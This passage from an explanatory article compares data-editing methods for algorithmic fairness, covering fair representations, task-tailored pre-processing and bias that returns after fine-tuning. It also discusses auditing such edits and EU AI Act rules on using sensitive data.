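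This is a poor result for the theory, because the program's recommended setting is α = 1. It isn't surprising, though, because the conditions guarantee that the best classifier on a set of vectors will be fair, but they don't cover how joyful a model's writing becomes when someone adds one of those vectors to its hidden state. The improvement at smaller values of α shows that the adjusted vector points in a useful direction, but the researchers had to find the right value by trial and error.

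The measurements are also fragile. Sharma and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 as the judge because its scores matched their own reading of the reviews better than those of GPT-4o, which the earlier steering research had used. They also asked it to rate coherence but discarded those ratings as nonsensical, so it is unclear whether the more joyful horror reviews were still good.

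## How the methods compare on reuse and on what can be inspected

An organisation that has corrected one dataset will soon have new applicants, and perhaps a new model or a new outcome to predict. For each of the eight approaches, the table shows which work the organisation would then have to repeat and what an outsider could check.

| Approach | What it edits | What the user must know | New records | New model | New task | What a person can inspect |
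|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a gender direction | A table of word vectors | Gendered word pairs, and which words should stay gendered | Reuse | Reuse with the same embedding | Reuse, but test again | Word lists, and each word's position on the direction |
| Erasing gender from a language model's vectors | The vector for each text | Gender labels for a sample of texts (for every text with MiMiC) | Reuse the formula | Refit for a new language model | Reuse LEACE; refit versions tied to a task | How well a predictor can still recover gender |
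| Cleaning records and text | Cells, rows or words | What counts as an error, or which attributes are admissible | Run the rules again | Reuse the file, but test again | Redo any edit that involves the outcome | Every row or sentence, before and after |
| Reweighting and relabelling | Weights or labels | Group and label of each training record | Recompute for new training data | Reuse | Redo | The weights, or a list of changed labels |
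| Collecting or generating data | The sample, or a causal model of it | Each group's error, or a causal graph | Collect or generate more | Reuse the data | Redo | The collection plan, or the list of cut edges |
| Changing inputs to a fixed model | One group's records | Everyone's group, and the model's answers | Reuse | Redo | Redo | How common each feature is, before and after |
| Repair by optimal transport | Both groups' features | Everyone's group | Reuse while the population is stable | Reuse | Reuse, for demographic parity only | How far each value moves in each group |
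| Nearest ideal distribution | A target for each group and label | Everyone's group and true label | No rule for people whose label is unknown | Reuse, but only the best classifier has a guarantee | Redo | Target averages and spreads |

Knowing whether a method changes a dataset or a distribution isn't enough to tell how reusable its correction is. LEACE edits vectors, and the same edit can be applied to later texts. The nearest ideal distribution describes a whole population without providing a rule for a new applicant.

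Whether an edited dataset can be reused for a new task depends largely on whether the edit used the true labels. Transport repair ignores them, so a lender and an insurer can use the same repaired file to pursue demographic parity. A correction that aims at equal opportunity uses the labels, so it must be redone when the outcome changes.

Reuse also depends on access to the data. Defrance and colleagues point out that outsiders can't correct a model's training data if that data is private.

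### Why no edit can guarantee fairness for every use

Learned fair representations (LFR), the re-encoding method that Calmon and colleagues used for comparison, was meant to encode people's records in a way that would make any classification algorithm fair. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful encoding can do this. They define a *representation* as any rule that turns a person's record into what the model receives, so the result covers edited rows as well as vectors.

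Suppose a repaired file contains only one feature, whether the applicant holds a certificate. Half the men and half the women hold it, so every rule based on the file satisfies demographic parity. The next year the employer advertises at a different college, and 90% of the men who apply hold the certificate but only 20% of the women do. A rule that picks everyone with a certificate now has a parity gap of 70 percentage points, although neither the rule nor the representation has changed.

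If a rule doesn't give everyone the same answer, some man and some woman must get different answers. (If it picks one man and rejects another, any woman's answer will differ from one of theirs.) The proof uses the extreme case of a population that contains only men like this man and women like this woman, where the parity gap is 100 points. Therefore only a representation that makes everybody look the same is safe for every population, but such a representation is useless for prediction.

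Real populations are rarely so extreme, and a repair may work well enough on the ones an organisation meets. Lechner and colleagues give the example of a repair designed on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, which a bank branch then uses for 80 applicants from the smaller group and 37 from the larger one. The new ratio alone doesn't threaten demographic parity as they define it, although they treat it as a threat. Parity compares the rates within each group, so apart from chance variation it still holds when the groups' sizes change, provided each group's applicants have the same mix of features as before. It could fail at the branch if the mix of features within a group is different there.

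Equalised odds can fail even if the population never changes. Suppose a representation contains enough information to predict two outcomes perfectly:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable for a job | 50 | 50 |
| Would repay a loan | 60 | 40 |

A user could hire exactly the people who would repay a loan, which would mean hiring 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Half of each group is suitable for the job, so if the true and false positive rates were the same for men and women, the user would hire the same share of each. At least one of those rates must therefore differ.

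Lechner and colleagues prove this for pairs of tasks in general. If the groups' base rates differ in either task, no representation can allow perfect predictions for both and also guarantee equalised odds for every rule applied to it. They overlook one trivial exception, where the two tasks are exact opposites, such as predicting repayment and predicting default.

An employer has little reason to hire people based on whether they would repay a loan, unless the aim is to favour men. Lechner and colleagues call a user with that aim malicious, as distinct from one who only wants accurate predictions. If the guarantee covers only the most accurate classifier for each task, the problem in the example disappears. The most accurate hiring rule selects the 50 suitable men and 50 suitable women, and the most accurate lending rule selects the 60 men and 40 women who would repay. Neither rule makes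 any errors, so both satisfy equalised odds.

Sharma and colleagues restrict their guarantee in the same way. The restricted guarantee doesn't cover a change in the population, such as a fall in one group's base rate. Lechner and colleagues add that the guarantee may fail for a user who has only a sample, because that user may not find the best classifier.

*Fair Representation* (2021) proves that a representation can satisfy seven group fairness measures exactly if the measures don't conflict, and approximately if they do. But Lechner and colleagues found that most positive results of this kind, if not all, assume that the designer knows the distribution on which fairness will later be measured. An employer doesn't know this distribution if its applicants change from year to year.

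### Tailoring the edit to one task

A designer can edit the data for one task rather than for every task and still let users choose their own models. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) argue in *Task-tailored Pre-processing* that this preserves more accuracy than a general repair.

They measure dependence with the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation, ρ. It is the highest correlation that anyone could obtain between some function of the data and some function of the group. It is zero only when the data and the group are independent, and 1 when one determines the other. A general repair tries to make ρ small for the whole record, while a tailored one tries to make it small for the model's predictions. Since a model computes its predictions from the record,

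ρ(predictions, group) ≤ ρ(record, group)

Suppose a dataset contains test scores and heights, and only the scores help to predict job performance. If men and women have the same distribution of scores, the predictions of a model that uses only the scores are already unrelated to sex. A general-purpose repair of the dataset would still have to change the heights, because they help to predict a person's sex.

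Every edit that meets the general requirement also meets the tailored one, so a tailored program can choose from more edits. How much accuracy this preserves depends on the data.

Sohn and colleagues' program looks for the edit that minimises

average loss of a model trained on the edited data + λ ρ(predictions, group)

within limits on how far it may change the features and labels. It edits the data, trains a neural network on the result, and uses another network to estimate how strongly the predictions depend on group. It then adjusts the edit and repeats the process. When it has finished, users train whatever models they like on the edited data.

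The formula doesn't include those users' models, so Sohn and colleagues assume that the program's own neural network is flexible enough to imitate any of them. They prove that the network's gain in fairness then carries over to a user's model, minus an amount that grows with the size of the edits and with the disagreement between the two models' predictions. The proof also assumes that predictions change smoothly with the features, which isn't true of models built from decision trees.

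They tested the program on Adult, with sex as the group, and on newer census data about employment and public health insurance, with disability as the group. They trained five types of model on each edited dataset. The tailored edits usually balanced accuracy and demographic parity slightly better than reweighing or the general repairs did. Reweighing did well with gradient boosting but worse with the other models. FairRR, a rival tailored method that randomises labels, failed badly with nearest neighbours.

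The results of the general repairs varied about as little across types of model as those of the new program, probably because the repairs don't rely on any particular model. They also need no knowledge of the task. Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that their program needs more computing power, and a publisher would have to run it again for every outcome.

On the insurance data, where prediction is hard, allowing the program to edit labels raised a neural network's AUROC from 0.715 to 0.804 under the tightest limit on changes to features. But Sohn and colleagues measured these scores against the edited labels, so the scores show that the edited outcomes are easier to predict than the real ones. The researchers warn that training on edited labels makes a model less accurate about real outcomes.

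Fairness constraints in training did slightly better than the tailored edits, as expected, since they adjust the model itself. But each constraint applies to only one model and requires control over how that model is trained. A tailored edit can be reused across many models for one task, and a general repair can be reused across many tasks. In these results, wider reuse came with a somewhat worse balance between accuracy and fairness. Defrance and colleagues also cite evidence from André Cruz and Moritz Hardt that setting a separate threshold for each group on the best available model does at least as well as editing the data or constraining training.

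Sohn and colleagues' guarantee covers only users who train a model to predict the chosen outcome. Their claim that a publisher can use the method to ensure fairness whatever the recipients' ethics is therefore too strong. In the example above, a tailored edit can leave the heights unchanged, so a user who wants to favour men can pick tall applicants.

### When bias returns after fine-tuning

Reuse is a particular problem for language models because developers usually *fine-tune* them, training them further on examples of a specific task. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and can undo an earlier correction.

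*Causal-Debias* (Zhou, Mao and colleagues, 2023) used SEAT, a sentence-based version of the WEAT association test, to measure gender bias before and after fine-tuning. The table gives average effect sizes, where zero means no measured bias. The three fine-tuning tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and matching questions with answers.

| Model | Before | After reviews | After grammar | After questions |
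|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| BERT, trained with gender-swapped text | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| BERT with Auto-Debias | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| BERT with Sent-Debias | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| RoBERTa | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| RoBERTa with Context-Debias | 1.09 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Auto-Debias, which adjusts BERT's parameters, had the lowest score at first. After training on film reviews, it scored higher than uncorrected BERT. Zhou and colleagues tried seven debiasing methods on BERT with the three tasks, and bias rose in 16 of the 21 results. They suggest that the methods may have hidden the bias instead of removing it, or that the new training data contained its own stereotypes.

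The effect didn't occur in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. Context-Debias initially made RoBERTa's score worse, but after fine-tuning, the debiased model had a lower (better) score than ordinary RoBERTa on all three tasks. However, it was less accurate on film reviews, at 80.3% compared with 94.8%.

The results also depend on the test. On CrowS-Pairs, where a score of 50 means no preference for stereotyped sentences, the Auto-Debias model was 4.9 points from 50 before training on film reviews and 5.0 points afterwards, so by that measure hardly any bias returned. Ordinary BERT went from 7.3 points away to 3.2, and none of the six debiased versions that Zhou and colleagues tested this way ended closer to 50 than that. Both tests measure associations inside the model, which may not reliably predict how it treats people.

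Other studies also give mixed results. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first trained models on one or more tasks with a penalty for bias, then fine-tuned them on another task without it. It reports that the reduction in bias could carry over, in tests that included detecting hate speech and predicting occupations from short biographies. The penalty applied to a model's work on a real task, which may be why the benefit lasted better than that of Auto-Debias.

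*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) corrected the text before fine-tuning three newer models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The correction succeeded on the text itself, but its effect on the models varied considerably between benchmarks. Models fine-tuned on the uncorrected text also changed, so much of the apparent improvement may have come from fine-tuning alone. Without that comparison, an experiment would overstate the correction's effect.

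These results support correcting bias during fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues do this by adding gender-swapped sentences and similar sentences from other sources to the training data, and penalising the model if its performance differs between the versions. On BERT, their method scored 0.11, 0.11 and 0.15 on the three tasks, lower than any of the seven earlier methods. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) uses distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on the hardest of several possible data distributions. It reports a significant reduction in bias with little loss of performance.

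A developer who prefers to edit the model's vectors with LEACE should fit the edit after fine-tuning, which changes the vectors' means and covariances.

### Edited rows, vector directions and group statistics

A list of edited rows is the easiest kind of change to check. If an employer corrects the labels of 20 women whom assessors wrongly marked as unsuitable, an auditor can read each woman's file and decide whether the correction was right. Checking each row becomes impractical when the list is long. An auditor who read thousands of changed rows could approve each of them and still overlook a pattern, such as most of the corrections being made to younger women's records.

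A group statistic shows the overall pattern but not which individuals' records changed. In the same example, the women's recorded base rate rises from 30% to 50%, but it would rise by the same amount if the employer had relabelled 20 unsuitable women instead of the 20 misjudged ones. The table of changed features for a fixed model also doesn't identify whose records the program will alter. A careful auditor would ask for both the summary and a random sample of the edited records.

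A direction in vector space is harder to read than either, because it is a list of several hundred numbers with no individual meaning. *VERB* (Rathore, Dev and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that draws the edit as a sequence of pictures. The program first plots a few chosen words in two dimensions, then rotates the plot so the gender direction runs left to right. "Nurse" and "receptionist" appear towards one side and "banker" and "engineer" towards the other. The program then removes each word's gender component, so that all the words fall on one vertical line, and draws a new plot of the result.

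The program also lets users compare four ways of finding the direction:

- the main direction along which a set of gendered words varies
- the main direction of the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she"
- the difference between the average male word and the average female word
- the direction that best separates male words from female ones in a linear classifier

Rathore and colleagues found surprising differences between the four methods, so anyone inspecting an edit needs to know which method and which gendered words the developer used, and the resulting direction. A two-dimensional plot of a few words can look neutral even though, as Gonen and Goldberg found, the words' neighbours in the other dimensions still reveal their old gender leaning.

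Readable columns can also mislead an inspector who considers them one at a time. Lechner and colleagues prove that adding the same feature can make the most accurate model fairer or less fair, depending on which other features it uses. Suppose 30% of men and 30% of women are suitable, and the file contains each applicant's sex but no other useful information. The most accurate model rejects everyone, so the true positive rate is zero for both sexes. Adding a test that works perfectly for men but not at all for women creates a gap of 100 percentage points. If the file already contained a test that worked perfectly for women but not at all for men, adding the men's test would instead close a gap of that size.

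### Which words an edit changes

An inspector can also check whether an edit changed the items it was meant to change. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, propose a measure for this that gives each word its own score. For each word, it lists the word's similarity to every other word in the original embedding, makes the same list for the edited embedding, and calculates the cosine between the two lists:

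score(i) = cos(Kᵢ, K′ᵢ)

Kᵢ is the list for word *i* before the edit, and K′ᵢ is the list after it. A score of 1 means the word has kept its position relative to the others. If a word's similarities to two other words were 0.7 and 0.2, and the edit swapped them, the score would be 0.28/0.53, or about 0.53.

Kolling and colleagues applied the measure to three debiased versions of GloVe. GN-GloVe concentrates gender in a single coordinate, GP-GloVe tries to remove stereotypes while preserving legitimate information about gender, and the third version combines the two methods. The test set contained three kinds of word pair: gendered by definition ("waiter" and "waitress"), stereotyped ("doctor" and "nurse") and neutral ("dog" and "cat").

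Words gendered by definition changed the most in all three versions. GP-GloVe barely changed most words. The other two versions mainly increased the gender component of words like "waitress" instead of reducing it in words like "nurse".

This casts doubt on the usual test for such embeddings, which measures how well they distinguish definitional pairs from stereotyped ones. Making "waiter" and "waitress" more strongly gendered improves the score even if "doctor" and "nurse" stay as gendered as before. GN-GloVe and the combined version had done well on this test.

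GN-GloVe's training deliberately pushes male and female words apart, so Kolling and colleagues overstate the result for this method when they say it completely contradicts what one would expect of debiasing. Zhao and colleagues also found a smaller gender component in GN-GloVe's occupation words. The stereotyped words did, however, change unexpectedly little by comparison. The study didn't include hard debiasing, which edits neutral words directly, so the finding may not apply to that method.

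### Understanding an edit and justifying it

Someone can understand an edit perfectly and still be unable to justify it to the person it affects, as with the lender that removes job changes from women's records at random.

Erasing gender from a language model's vectors is the reverse case. Few applicants could follow the formula, but many would accept its purpose, which is to stop a CV screener from using their sex. That purpose alone doesn't justify a particular decision. If the edit also makes a female nurse's CV look less like a nurse's, as LEACE can, she has a reasonable complaint.

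Correcting a mistaken label is easier to defend than reweighing, because the employer can justify the change to the applicant with evidence that an assessor misjudged her. Reweighing relies on a claim about groups. A weight of 1.6 for every hired woman may be a sensible response to past discrimination, but the weight doesn't depend on whether the employer treated any particular woman unfairly.

Article 26(11) of the European Union's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to tell people when those systems make or help make decisions about them (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The paragraph doesn't mention edits to a person's record.

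Article 26(4) may matter more for methods that change inputs. It requires an organisation that controls a high-risk system's input data to ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A lender that deletes real job changes from women's records would have to argue that the altered records still meet this standard. It could argue that the original records led the model to make more false predictions of default about women, but it is unclear from the article's wording whether that argument would succeed.

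### Access to group labels

As the table shows, some approaches need group labels only to design the correction, while others need them for every new person. Sohn and colleagues' program needs them for every new applicant, because the user must edit each new applicant's record in the same way as the training data. Defrance and colleagues note that collecting sensitive information for every prediction raises privacy concerns and is often infeasible.

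The methods also differ in the form of group labels they accept. Defrance and colleagues' benchmark includes four methods that edit data before training. LFR accepts only two groups. The other three accept any number of categories, so a user can define one for Black women, but none can treat sex and race as separate attributes at the same time. Sohn and colleagues designed their program to accept several attributes together, including continuous ones such as age.

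European data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An employer therefore faces stricter rules when it checks a model for racial bias than when it checks for sex bias.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and changed the rules for such checks. According to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the legal basis for using sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and reduce bias.

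The law firm DLA Piper explains that under the new rule, Article 4a, providers of high-risk systems may use special-category data only as far as strictly necessary, and only if they meet all of the listed conditions. One condition is that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the Omnibus weakens or complicates the safeguards on this kind of data.

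A test of strict necessity seems to favour methods that use few labels. A provider that could get the same result by fitting LEACE on a sample would struggle to argue that it needs every applicant's ethnicity for MiMiC. The condition about synthetic data is complicated, because a program that generates artificial records with realistic differences between ethnic groups must first learn those differences from real people's data.

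A provider may also be allowed to process a label without being allowed to base decisions on it. If it lawfully uses ethnicity to detect bias and then edits each applicant's record according to ethnicity, it still has to show that the edits comply with discrimination law.
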